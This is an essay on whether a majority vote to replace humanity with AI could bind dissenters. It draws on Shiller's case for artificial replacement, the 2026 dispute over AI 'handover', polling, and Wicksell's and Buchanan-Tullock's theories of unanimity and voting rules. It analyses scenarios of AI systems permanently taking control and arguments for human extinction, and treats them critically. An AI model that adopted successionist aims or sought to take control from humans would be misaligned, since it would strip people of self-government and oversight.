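# Unanimity, Dissent and Opt-Out Rights in a Vote on Replacing Humanity with AI

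## What a vote on human replacement would decide

Human replacement means artificial minds taking the place of humanity, with the human population ending or giving up control of its future. The idea has a small literature in academic philosophy and a larger, louder one on blogs and podcasts. In the autumn of 2026, the business press covered it when leaders of the big AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever let machines run the world. Much of the writing is about what "we" should do, whether that is to step aside, hand over control or refuse. Eight billion people would never all agree on any of these. If the world voted and most people chose replacement, it is far from obvious that the result would bind those who voted no.

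How much those people stand to lose depends on what the ballot proposes. "Replacement" covers four quite different arrangements, and an objection that is decisive against one can be weak against another.

### Four proposals under one name

In *replacement by killing*, someone kills living people so that successors can take over. A dissenter (a person who voted against replacement, or who would refuse it if asked) loses her life and everything else she had. Few if any people in the present debate advocate this. The case is still a useful test, because a theory of voting is incomplete if it cannot explain why a landslide vote to kill the minority does not bind that minority.

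*Replacement by ending births* kills nobody. Humans stop having children, and the last generation dies of old age among its AI successors. Suppose only the people who voted yes give up having children. A dissenter then keeps her full procreative liberty, the freedom to decide whether to have children without being prevented or compelled. She loses company and much of the world her children would have grown up in, but the dissenters' children carry humanity on. Humanity ends this way only if everyone able to have children agrees to stop, or if someone forces those who refuse.

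*Handover* leaves humans alive, while AI systems permanently make the decisions that govern the world. A dissenter's loss is harder to pin down here. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that control always belongs to a particular person or group at a particular level. Under a benevolent AI, a dissenter might run her household and career as well as before, or better, but have no say in anything above that level. The paper also summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between domination (AI systems actively exercise power over humans), incapacitation (they undermine people's power to get desirable things) and disenfranchisement (they play the key role in determining humanity's future). The pleasant versions of handover are supposed to avoid incapacitation,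 but every version disenfranchises people. One voter among billions never had much influence to lose, but handover makes the loss permanent, whereas the losing side in an ordinary election can try again in a few years.

In *partial replacement*, successors replace those who consent, while dissenters continue as a human community. In principle, this option takes the least from dissenters. A dissenter keeps her life, her chance of having children and some self-government, but she loses most of the people she shared the planet with, and her community lives beside successors stronger than itself. The value of what she keeps depends on terms that any proposal for separate human territory would have to specify.

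### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Derek Shiller made a clear philosophical case for replacement in his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which argues for what he calls the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

1. Humans will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out of those minds the vices and frailties that afflict humans.
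3. Where people can greatly raise the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do it, even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that sustain human lives would produce more well-being if people spent them on artificial creatures.
5. The change would cost existing humans comparatively little.

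On this view, once artificial lives are significantly better than human ones and a more efficient use of resources, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources it used to its successors.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. The first covers consciousness, the capacity for happiness, creativity, personal relationships and free will "in whatever sense we have it". He grants that consciousness is the controversial item but discusses it only in a footnote, where he argues that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, then artificial creatures can act as humans act, and there is considerable pressure to think they would feel as humans feel. This matters because if the successors turn out to have no experiences, replacement exchanges billions of lives for machinery. The second premise rests on the point that evolution selected for survival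 rather than well-being, which left humans with ageing, cruelty, arbitrary prejudice and desires that nothing could satisfy. Shiller assumes that designers can do better, which many of the people who were most alarmed about AI in 2026 doubt.

Shiller defends the third premise from a principle he expects most readers to share: people should not benefit themselves when doing so harms future generations far more. The standard example is global warming. Policies made today affect who meets whom and who has which children, so the people who will suffer from a hotter planet would mostly not have existed under a cleaner policy. If it is still wrong to worsen the future, the wrong must lie in choosing a future with lower well-being over one with higher, since those people are not made worse off than they would have been. Shiller argues that there is then equal reason to choose the higher over the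 lower, so the duty not to harm the future brings with it a duty to benefit it. He thinks the distinction between doing harm and merely allowing it is too suspect to separate the two duties. He adds that almost any policy with distant effects does some good and some harm, so a morality that counted only the harm would forbid nearly everything.

One objection is that people must not make the future worse than it is on course to be, but need not make it better. Shiller replies, in another footnote, that when the whole future depends on the choice, there may be no present course to compare against. A vote complicates this reply a little, because every ballot has a status quo, the arrangement that stays in force if the proposal fails, and voters can compare the proposal with that. This does not settle whether a baseline that comes from a ballot's wording has any moral weight.

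The thesis follows from the principle with little further argument. Shiller borrows from Julian Savulescu, who had argued that prospective parents should select the possible child with the best expected life. If that child is artificial, then by the same reasoning they should have that one. Shiller prefers his own principle because a lasting utopia would benefit generations beyond the next one.

The premise about resources also counts against partial replacement, since on this reasoning any land that dissenters kept would do more good in the successors' hands. Shiller mentions a stronger thesis, which he finds about as plausible, that humans should end all animal life on Earth for the same reason. The harm to people already alive limits the argument, as do some restrictions that he states outright. He writes that the proposal does not justify forcing the change on existing people and does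 not require anyone to commit suicide. He has in mind replacement over generations or a gradual dying out, in enough comfort that the last humans need not despair, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. He concludes that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he leaves open whether it is a duty and allows that people may have a right to natural children.

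The phrase "cost to ourselves" is the weak point of the Future Beneficence Principle when people disagree, because it treats very different losses as one. A person who never wanted descendants may lose almost nothing when births end, while for someone who hoped for grandchildren it could be the worst loss of her life. Someone whom Shiller persuades has a reason to vote yes and to try to persuade her neighbours. But the argument gives her no authority over a neighbour who remains unpersuaded, and Shiller does not claim that it does.

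### Who wants humans gone, and who wants AI in charge

The public dispute from October to December 2026 was mostly about handover, and it is easy to confuse with an older, smaller one about extinction.

People who would accept a world without humans are called successionists. Sigal Samuel of Vox, quoted by Émile Torres (2026) in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, defines them as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humans go extinct. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) gives examples in *Handing over humanity*. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis describes humans as "an intermediary step" and a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Elon Musk has used the same image, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Teslo, who had moved to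 San Francisco three weeks before, had also overheard people say that it would be fine for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, though she does not think the view is common.

Torres thinks the label hides a bigger group. Many technologists dislike the idea of alien machines displacing humanity and would rather become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into software. Some of them hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, that biological humans would live alongside these successors. Torres finds this "totally implausible" because the new beings would have no use for biological humans, who would go on consuming resources. This prediction deserves some caution because it concerns the motives of beings that do not exist, but it relies on the same scarcity as Shiller's fourth premise. A dissenter who wants to stay biological may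 not care much whether the minds that crowd her out began as computer programs or as humans.

Handover has many more supporters. Teslo describes it as an "ostensibly optimistic" vision in which humans live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She mainly discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which sets out several versions and, on her reading, favours one titled "God". If humanity built a godlike AI and satisfied itself that the AI was fully aligned (that it wanted what it ought to want), Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Michael Parekh's *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026) lists five such visions, from "Kemalist AI" through "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman" to "God".

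Estimates of support for AI handover tend to conflate expecting it with wanting it. Teslo's first source, who builds AI at a large lab, told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but better than everybody dying. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. This estimate is only one observer's impression.

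The quarrel became one between companies on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios, Madison Mills (2026) wrote that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman's colleague Dean Ball calls acceptance of handover the "silent consensus" of AI safety circles, but told Axios that some people think it is good and others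 don't.

Amodei replied the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will to AI, but Axios stood by its story. His reply depends on a distinction reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He opposes an AI that governs society, but often favours one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that his rivals recite slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

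The distinction between delegation and handover is sound, though limited. Unlike the owner of a self-driving car, who can sell it and buy a bicycle, a population that has handed over control cannot change its mind. By that standard, most of the remarks Mills collected concern delegation and fall well short of handover. The closest is a passage in a 2024 essay in which Amodei sketches one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Williams thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), however, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements over the years in *Being Against Handoverism*.

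Mowshowitz argues that every plan he knows of for avoiding handover is at least as bad as handover, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, a voter who rejects handover while development of superintelligence continues may be voting for a status quo that cannot last.

This argument has touched on consent only in passing. Teslo remarks that it is hard to see where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and holds that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Both worry about a few people deciding for the many. Neither considers a case in which a majority chooses handover in a fair vote. Legitimacy and self-determination could then conflict, because a democratic process would have produced the result but the dissenters would still have lost their part in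 governing themselves.

### How many people would vote yes

Polls suggest that few Americans would currently vote to replace humanity with AI. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% want humans to make all major decisions, 67% take a negative view of an AI-run future, 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it is extremely or very important that their government keep AI under human control.

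These figures concern handover and come from one rich country, so they are no guide to how many people would accept the end of the human population. The closest evidence is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. But that concern is not a considered answer to a proposal. A person can fear accidental extinction and have no settled view about a slow, voluntary and comfortable end some centuries away. Opinion could also shift a great deal once people had lived for decades beside artificial minds that they liked. A lopsided vote for replacement is therefore hypothetical, and today's polls make it look unlikely. It is worth considering because the dissenter's position is hardest to defend when nearly everyone disagrees with her.

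### The ballot, the rule and the right

Suppose about six billion adults, roughly everyone over eighteen, take part in a single world vote on replacement, and the count is honest. If 90% vote for replacement and 10% against, 5.4 billion people are in favour and 600 million are opposed. Those 600 million are more than the population of any country except India and China.

Whether the proposal passes depends on the decision rule. A majority rule requires more than half the votes, here three billion and one, and the proposal passes easily. A supermajority rule requires some stated share above one half. The proposal passes if that share is two thirds, barely passes at nine tenths, and fails at nineteen twentieths. Under a unanimity rule, it passes only if every person entitled to a say accepts it, so any one of the 600 million refusals would be enough to defeat it.

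A rule of this kind determines when a proposal has passed, but not which proposals a group may put to a vote. A club of ten can vote nine to one to spend the club's money on a party, but not to spend the dissenting member's savings on it, even if the vote follows the club's rules exactly. The savings belong to her, and the others have a duty to her to leave them alone.

When philosophers say that someone holds a right against another person, they mean roughly what the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, writing early in the twentieth century, called a claim. One person has a claim against another when the other owes her a duty. If you have a claim against your neighbour that he stay out of your house, he owes you a duty to stay out. Because he owes it to you, you can release him from it, as you do whenever you invite him in. This release is called a waiver, and it can be as narrow as you like,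 covering one guest for one evening. Nobody else in the street can invite him in on your behalf, no matter how many of them want him to come.

Hohfeld also distinguished powers from immunities. A *power* is an ability to change what people owe one another, as when you waive your own claim. You have an *immunity* when someone else lacks such a power over you. The vote binds the dissenters only if the majority has a power over their claims; otherwise they have an immunity. Majorities, or the parliaments that act for them, do have some powers of this kind. A legislature can extinguish a farmer's right to keep a railway off her field, usually with compensation, and few people think it exceeds its authority by doing so. So we can't assume that a right always overrides a vote. The four forms of replacement affect different claims, such as those to life, to having children and to a share in government,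 and the majority could have a power over some of them but not others.

A yes vote may waive the voter's own claims, if she understood what she was giving up. On that reading, the world vote produces 5.4 billion waivers. The 600 million adults who did not vote yes have waived nothing, and neither have the roughly two billion children who were too young to vote.

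## Wicksell's case for unanimous consent

One way to deal with the 600 million people who voted no is to improve the offer until they accept it. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell worked out a procedure of this kind for taxes in 1896. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), the English translation of his German essay, he calls it more a method for securing whatever justice is attainable in practice than a new principle.

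Wicksell wanted taxpayers to have the same protection as shoppers, who do not have to buy a coat for more than they think it is worth. He considered it a "blatant injustice" to make someone pay for an activity that does nothing for her or works against her interests (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 2232*, 2017). Parliaments of his time usually voted on spending and revenue separately, so a majority could vote itself a benefit and make people who got nothing from it pay much of the bill.

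### Voting on the benefit and the bill together

Under Wicksell's procedure, anyone who proposes a new public expense must also propose the taxes that will pay for it, and parliament votes on the two as one package. If some members object, the proposer can change who pays what and try again. The package passes only when nearly everyone accepts it. Filoso (2026) points out in *The Impossible Unanimity* that only the decision is voluntary, since the state collects the taxes by force once a package has passed.

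Suppose Anna, Bo and Carl are considering a bridge that costs 90. They value it differently because Anna would cross it every day and Carl hardly ever would.

| Taxpayer | Value of the bridge | Equal share | Gain or loss | Adjusted share | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 30 | +30 | 50 | +10 |
| Bo | 40 | 30 | +10 | 33 | +7 |
| Carl | 10 | 30 | −20 | 7 | +3 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | +20 | 90 | +20 |

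With equal shares and majority rule, Anna and Bo outvote Carl, who pays 30 for a bridge worth 10 to him. If Carl has a veto, he blocks the bridge, which gives the other two a reason to offer him better terms. If Anna pays 50, Bo 33 and Carl 7, all three gain. The total gain is 20 under both arrangements, so the new shares change only how it is divided.

If the cost rises to 114, the bridge is worth only 110 to the three of them together, so every way of dividing the cost leaves at least one person worse off. Anna and Bo would still win a majority vote for equal shares of 38, because they would gain 22 and 2 while Carl lost 28. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) quotes the general claim that if a project creates more value than it costs, some division of the costs exists that everyone can approve. If nobody can find one, Wicksell regarded that failure as the only possible proof that the project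 is not worth its cost, and thought the state should drop it.

He called it the only possible proof because no official can know what a bridge is worth to each taxpayer and add up the amounts. Carl can lie and say that the bridge is worth 3 to him in the hope of paying less. The veto makes this more tempting, which is the scheme's greatest weakness.

Wicksell was optimistic about finding a division of the cost that everyone would accept, because the gains from good projects can be very large. In his example, a road or bridge costs 100,000 marks a year to keep open. A toll of ten pfennigs covers exactly that cost with a million crossings a year. If crossing is free, people cross ten million times, and he values those crossings at 226,000 marks or more. That leaves a surplus of at least 126,000 marks for taxpayers to share, so nobody has to match taxes to benefits exactly. A household could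 pay twice its proportionate share and still do better than under the toll.

People who favour replacement expect artificial minds to create a far bigger surplus than any bridge could. If they are right, there should be plenty to offer dissenters, though dissenters may not want anything that the surplus could buy.

### How close to unanimity

Wagner writes in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy* that Wicksell relaxed his principle to approximate unanimity and illustrated it with fractions such as three quarters and seven eighths. Filoso also lists five eighths. Wicksell had in mind votes by a parliament elected by proportional representation, which would serve as a small model of the population.

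A 90% vote for replacement would clear all of these thresholds, since seven eighths is 87.5%. Any argument from Wicksell on behalf of the 600 million therefore has to address his reasons for accepting less than unanimity, which were practical. When every member has a veto, bargaining is slow and expensive, one refusal can stop what almost everyone wants, and a holdout (a person who withholds consent to extract a better price) can blackmail the rest. Wagner compares choosing a threshold to choosing between two kinds of error, because a low threshold lets through projects that are not worth their cost to taxpayers and a high one blocks some that are. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock later built a theory of voting rules on this trade-off.

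The first kind of error is mild in a budget vote, where someone in the outvoted eighth pays too much for a canal this year and may be on the winning side next year. If replacement means killing people, the same error would kill her. The concession makes sense for canals, but extending it to replacement would require showing that blocking replacement is about as bad as wrongly imposing it.

Wicksell was also less afraid of vetoes than his willingness to settle for a supermajority suggests. In his conclusion, he admitted that a minority could abuse its veto, but he described obstruction as a weapon of despair, used mostly by people whose rights the majority had violated. Other parties can retaliate against a minority that abuses its power. He saw no way to control a majority except by letting the minority refuse its consent.

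Wicksell came closest to demanding complete agreement when he discussed public debt. Under his scheme a minority could veto a new expense and give notice to end many existing ones, but it could not end the interest payments on a loan, because the state has promised to make them. A loan thus commits a community to something it cannot later escape, and much of the burden can fall on people with little or no voice in parliament, including later generations. Wicksell thought the agreement of all parties was their only possible safeguard, and that parliament should drop an expense if it could not reach near-unanimity on how to finance it. Replacing humanity with AI would be an extreme case of both an inescapable commitment and a burden on people with little or no voice in the decision.

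Wicksell made an exception for spending that a society cannot avoid, which he thought the constitution should provide for in advance. But he warned that a majority easily mistakes its own large interests for political necessities. The warning applies to anyone who argues that no one's consent to a handover is needed because it is coming whatever people want.

### The fair starting point

A veto protects whatever people already have, including things they should not have. Wicksell accepted this and made his rule conditional on the existing distribution of property and income being just, since he held that just taxation presupposes it. If the state makes a thief return what he stole, the thief has made no sacrifice and nobody owes him compensation. Where titles to property are doubtful, Wicksell held that the community has a right and even a duty to revise them, and that it would be absurd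 to wait for the people who profit from them to agree. Even then he wanted an overwhelming majority to approve the revision, for the sake of social stability.

One of Wicksell's examples comes from a gold rush in an Australian colony. Settlers had bought land there but not yet occupied it, and when prospectors found gold, the owners hurried to claim it. The legislature cancelled the sales. Wicksell approved, because both sides had understood the contracts to be about fields and pasture. He also wanted the public to take most of what landowners gain when land values rise as cities grow. Thomas reports that Wicksell also favoured confiscatory inheritance taxes, but in the essay Wicksell calls it an illusion to expect such taxes to cure inequality, and prefers a limit on how much any one person may inherit.

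A majority that may decide which holdings are legitimate could apparently also decide what everyone pays, which would be a loophole in the unanimity rule. Wicksell replied that abolishing a type of holding openly and permanently is different from taking people's property whenever the state needs money. Filoso thinks the difficulty remains because redistribution imposes losses that a unanimity rule could never authorise, so the same rules cannot produce both consent and a just distribution.

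Wicksell's exception gives little support to replacement. Supporters might argue that, if Shiller is right that artificial minds would make better use of the Earth's resources, humans may hold the planet the way the settlers held the gold. But Wicksell's examples involve windfalls and sales that never covered the thing in dispute, and an owner's title to a field is not defective because someone else would make better use of it. The argument fails completely for a person's life, which she did not acquire at anyone's expense. It has some force against very large claims to territory. If dissenters in a partial replacement demanded half the planet for a tenth of the population, others could fairly ask what entitled them to it.

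### Paying dissenters to accept

To apply Wicksell's method, supporters of replacement would put the plan and its terms to the vote together and keep improving the terms for those who refuse.

Someone paid to die cannot use the money afterward. People do accept small risks of death for pay. A roofer might take an extra 1,000 dollars a year for a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall, which implies a value of ten million dollars for a life, but it does not follow that she would let someone kill her for that sum. A parent might give up her life to provide for her children, but if the successors replace everybody, the children die too. Anyone seeking consent could therefore offer only a better life beforehand. A very old or very sick person might accept that, but few healthy thirty-year-olds would.

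People differ more on what payment, if any, would make them accept childlessness. Many already have fewer children for the sake of money, work or freedom, so they would accept some sum. Others go through years of fertility treatment and would refuse any amount. A dissenter who remains free to have children may still want compensation because those children would grow up in an emptier world, but then the payment can go to the parent when it is the children who should receive it.

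Self-government seems the cheapest of the three to compensate for, since a single vote has so little effect and many people don't vote. But after a handover, AI systems would control the courts, the currency and the law of property. A dissenter who had traded her share in government for a lifetime income could not make them keep paying it. A lump sum in advance would be little better, because they would also control what money could buy. Her compensation would be only as reliable as the AI systems, and she may have voted no because she doubted them.

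Some dissenters might accept no payment at all. Some of them may be bluffing, but if they are sincere, Wicksell's rule requires the others to drop the proposal, even though his reason for the rule no longer quite fits. In the bridge example, Carl's refusal of a bad deal was evidence about the total of everyone's gains and losses, because they were all in the same units. If a woman would not give up having children for any amount of money, there is no figure to put in her row of the table, and her refusal does not show that her loss outweighs the gains of 5.4 billion people. It is poor evidence that replacement would lower total welfare, but conclusive evidence that she has not released anyone from what they owe her.

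The terms can still change without any payment. Carl's share could be zero, with the bridge built where it does not touch his land. The equivalent here is to leave the dissenter out of the project, so a search for terms that everyone can accept leads towards partial replacement. That would satisfy a dissenter who objects to what would happen to her, but not one who thinks it wrong for humanity as a whole to give way to AI. The second dissenter would probably also regard any payment as a bribe.

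### Could pay, or does pay

Economists often use a weaker test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. At a cost of 90, the bridge passes even with equal shares, since Anna and Bo together gain 40 and Carl loses only 20. Wicksell would require Anna and Bo to compensate Carl by paying a larger share of the cost.

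The usual defence of the weaker test is that governments make thousands of decisions, so a person who loses from one will gain from others. Over a lifetime nearly everyone comes out ahead, and nobody has to work out compensation each time. This defence is reasonable for decisions like where to build a bridge, but it fails for one that kills the loser or permanently removes her from government, because there are no later decisions through which she could recover her loss.

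The result also depends heavily on how losses are measured. Suppose each of the 600 million dissenters owns 500 dollars and would give all of it to stay alive. Together they can offer 300 billion dollars. The 5.4 billion people who voted yes could outbid them at 56 dollars each, and replacement by killing would pass. If losses are instead measured by what the dissenters would accept in exchange for their lives, the proposal fails if even one of them would refuse any amount. Wicksell noticed a milder version of this problem. When poor people put a low money value on a public service, it may show only how badly they need the money.

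### Consent from duty and from despair

The method depends on inferring that if Anna agrees to the package, it does not make her worse off. But Wicksell allowed that a taxpayer may approve of an expense for purely selfish reasons or for altruistic ones. Anna's agreement therefore shows that she thinks the package is worth its price, all things considered, but it may not show that her own life will go better.

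For most taxes the gap is harmless, but in a vote on replacement, most voters could be altruists. A voter whom Shiller has convinced may long for grandchildren and still vote to end births, because she believes that future minds will live better lives than her grandchildren would have. If everyone voted as she did, the proposal would pass unanimously and could leave every voter worse off. The case for it would then rest entirely on the good it did the successors, and a unanimous vote is no evidence that they will be conscious or happy. Some neighbours might even vote yes only because each thinks the others want it. An altruist's consent still counts as a waiver, since people may make sacrifices, but it doesn't prove that she lost nothing.

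Despair weakens the inference in a different way. People decide whether to accept a package by comparing it with the status quo, so a terrible status quo can make almost anything acceptable. The AI developer who told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was better than everybody dying was making this kind of comparison, and it could be sound. A patient who agrees to a harsh operation because she would otherwise die has good reason to agree, and her consent is good evidence that the operation is better for her than no operation.

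The case would be different if the surgeon had poisoned her. Filoso summarizes Wicksell's requirement of a just starting point as "Consent under deprivation is void", and deprivation can take forms other than poverty. If companies build systems that make human government unworkable, then offer handover as the way out, a yes vote shows that people prefer handover to the situation the companies created. To learn whether handover benefits them, one would have to ask whether they would have accepted it before anyone built the systems.

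## Buchanan and Tullock on choosing a voting rule

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) also asked what people would accept in advance, but about voting rules rather than particular proposals. They imagined a person who does not know which side she will be on in future votes, and asked how large a majority she would want the rules to require. They credited Wicksell with inspiring many of their ideas.

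### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

Their sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, contains the model. Let x be the share of voters who must agree before the group can act. Whoever chooses x has to weigh two costs. The external cost is the loss she expects from decisions the group makes against her will. The decision cost is the time, bargaining and delay involved in reaching that share.

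External cost is highest when x is close to zero, because any single member can then commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a town that funds road repairs through a property tax and lets any resident order them. Each resident orders repairs to her own street, since she gets most of the benefit and pays a fraction of the bill, and the town spends far too much on roads. Under the same rule, one supporter of replacement among six billion adults could end humanity. As x rises, fewer decisions go against any given member. At x = 1, each member can veto anything that would harm her, so the external cost is zero.

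Decision cost rises with x, slowly at first and then very fast. When a proposal needs only half the voters, its supporters can ignore anyone who demands too much and ask someone else. When it needs nearly all of them, there is hardly anyone else to ask, so every voter can become the kind of holdout that worried Wicksell. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in large groups the cost of bargaining to full agreement might approach infinity.

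A small retreat from unanimity can greatly weaken a holdout's bargaining power. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the book's eighth chapter, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where a landowner can depart from the zoning plan unless a fifth of the neighbouring owners object. A neighbour with a veto might hold out for an enormous payment, but under the one-fifth rule she will probably accept a modest one because she can't count on enough others to object.

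The person chooses the required share of voters, x, that minimizes the sum of the two costs. The best share varies with the issue, and the reasoning gives no special status to one half. Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51% of the voters to 49%, and treated majority rule as one expedient among many.

### Unanimity when people choose the rules

The group needs a rule for choosing x, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock stop the regress by assuming unanimity, but only at the first, constitutional stage. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, their seventh chapter, the person choosing a rule expects it to govern a long series of separate decisions. She compares what she expects to gain when she wins with what she expects to lose when the others outvote her. If bargaining to full agreement every time would leave her worse off than losing occasionally,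 she accepts a lower x. Everyone else can make the same calculation, so the group may unanimously adopt a rule under which some members will later be outvoted. Decision cost is her only reason to accept less than unanimity, and without it she would insist on unanimity for every decision.

In Buchanan and Tullock's account, people's uncertainty is supposed to be real. Buchanan's standard example, according to the economics website Econlib, is the rules on who pays for an accident. People may know everything else about themselves, but hardly any know whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all can agree on a sensible rule. The philosopher John Rawls, by contrast, asked people to imagine that they did not know their own place in society.

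In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan insist that the founding agreement must include everyone it will govern, because a group that settled the terms among its own members and imposed them on others would destroy the arrangement's legitimacy. On this view, a nine-tenths majority for replacement would have authority only if all six billion adults had earlier agreed that nine tenths would be enough.

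### Decisions that take away rights

In chapter 6, Buchanan and Tullock treat decisions that "modify or restrict the structure of individual human or property rights" as a separate category. For these decisions, they draw an external-cost curve that stays high across most of the range and drops only when the required share of voters nears unanimity. A person who fears confiscation is therefore not much safer under a three-quarters rule than under a simple majority. She will put up with a lot of bargaining to get a rule near unanimity. If she can't get one, she may prefer to keep the matter out of collective decision-making and bear whatever harm other people's private actions do her.

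Replacement belongs in this category if anything does, and the passage is the book's best support for dissenters. But Buchanan and Tullock call for rules *near* unanimity, and their example is the zoning rule, which requires the agreement of only four fifths of the neighbours. A 90% vote for replacement would meet that requirement. The passage therefore supports a threshold far above one half, but not a veto for each dissenter.

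In chapter 8, Buchanan and Tullock argue that in a sharply divided community, people who fear for their lives and property will refuse anything less than near-unanimity, which is also hardest to reach there. They conclude that such a community should decide fewer things collectively. The world's adults are about as divided as a community could be.

A separate rule for dangerous decisions also keeps ordinary ones from being blocked. Aidt and Giovannoni (2004), in *Constitutional Rules*, analyse a simplified society without bargaining costs, in which a reform gives each winner a gain of w and each loser a loss of z. A person who doesn't know which group she will be in does best with a threshold of z/(w + z), which is 90% if the loss is nine times the gain and 99% if it is ninety-nine times. If a constitution has only one rule, the threshold has to be based on the average loss over all decisions.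 Suppose winners always gain 1, while losers lose 1 in 999 decisions out of a thousand and a million in the remaining one. The average loss is then about 1,000, and the best single threshold is 99.9%, even for ordinary decisions. As the rare loss grows without limit, the single rule approaches unanimity and blocks almost everything.

We can also use their formula as a quick check on the world vote. With 90% in favour, replacement is a good bet for someone who doesn't know whether she will win or lose only if a loser loses at most nine times what a winner gains. Replacement by killing would fail that test unless the winners' gains were extraordinary. Handover might pass, at least for dissenters who place little value on their share in government.

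### Whether an unlimited loss requires unanimity

Treating death as an unlimited loss does not by itself show that replacement by killing needs everyone's consent. Two formulas show what is missing from the argument that no saving in bargaining could justify the slightest risk of such a loss. Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without specific equations, so both formulas are invented here. In both, the external cost is L(1 − x), where x is the share of the group that must agree. This cost is L when almost anyone can commit the group, and it falls in a straight line to zero at unanimity.

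In the first, decision cost is 10x⁴, which climbs steeply but never exceeds 10. The total is

L(1 − x) + 10x⁴.

The total cost is lowest where raising the threshold slightly would add as much in bargaining costs as it would remove in external costs. That happens when L = 40x³, so the best x is the cube root of L/40. The table gives the total cost of three rules at three values of L.

| L | 50% rule | 79% rule | Unanimity |
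|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 40 | 20.6 | 12.3 | 10 |

The best rule is 50% when L is 5 and about 79% when L is 20. From L = 40 upward it is unanimity.

In the second formula, decision cost is 1/(1 − x), which grows without limit as x approaches one. The total is

L(1 − x) + 1/(1 − x),

and it is lowest when 1 − x equals one divided by the square root of L. The best rule is 90% when L is 100 and 99% when L is 10,000. A loss a hundred times larger again raises it only to 99.9%, which in the world vote would still let the majority overrule six million people. However large L becomes, the best rule never reaches unanimity.

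Whether to require unanimity therefore depends on how decision costs grow as well as on the size of the loss. A moderate loss is enough to require unanimity under the first formula, because winning the last few votes adds only a limited decision cost, but no finite loss is enough under the second. If L is infinite, the second formula can't rank the rules, since anything short of unanimity has an infinite external cost and unanimity has an infinite decision cost. The argument from unlimited loss works only if the cost of seeking everyone's agreement has a ceiling.

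It usually does have one, because people can give up. Suppose that the time wasted on bargaining and the lost benefits of the proposal come to 100 if they drop it. In the second formula, the total cost under the best rule is twice the square root of L, which passes 100 once L exceeds 2,500. Beyond that point, the person would rather not let the group decide by any of these majorities. A very large loss is therefore a reason not to give a majority this power at all, an option that Buchanan and Tullock mention for people who fear confiscation. Supporters of replacement could answer that dropping the proposal would mean losing far more than 100, either because the successors' lives would be so good or because the status quo is itself dangerous. Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, also objects more generally that nobody can escape vulnerability to other people's authority.

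Mueller (2003), in *Rights and Citizenship in the European Union*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He finds that unanimity is the best rule when losers stand to lose vastly more than winners gain. But the people writing the constitution can see that such proposals will nearly always fail after long and useless debate, so they avoid the debate by including a right that forbids the majority to act. His example is the practice of a minority religion, which may irritate the neighbours a little but matters enormously to the believers.

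Rights based on expected costs can change when those expectations change, and Mueller acknowledges that the rights in his theory are relative. He notes that the European Convention on Human Rights, as first adopted, protected life except in the case of the death penalty, and banned forced labour except for military service. A dissenter might hope for a firmer right than one that lapses when the expected benefits of killing her are large enough.

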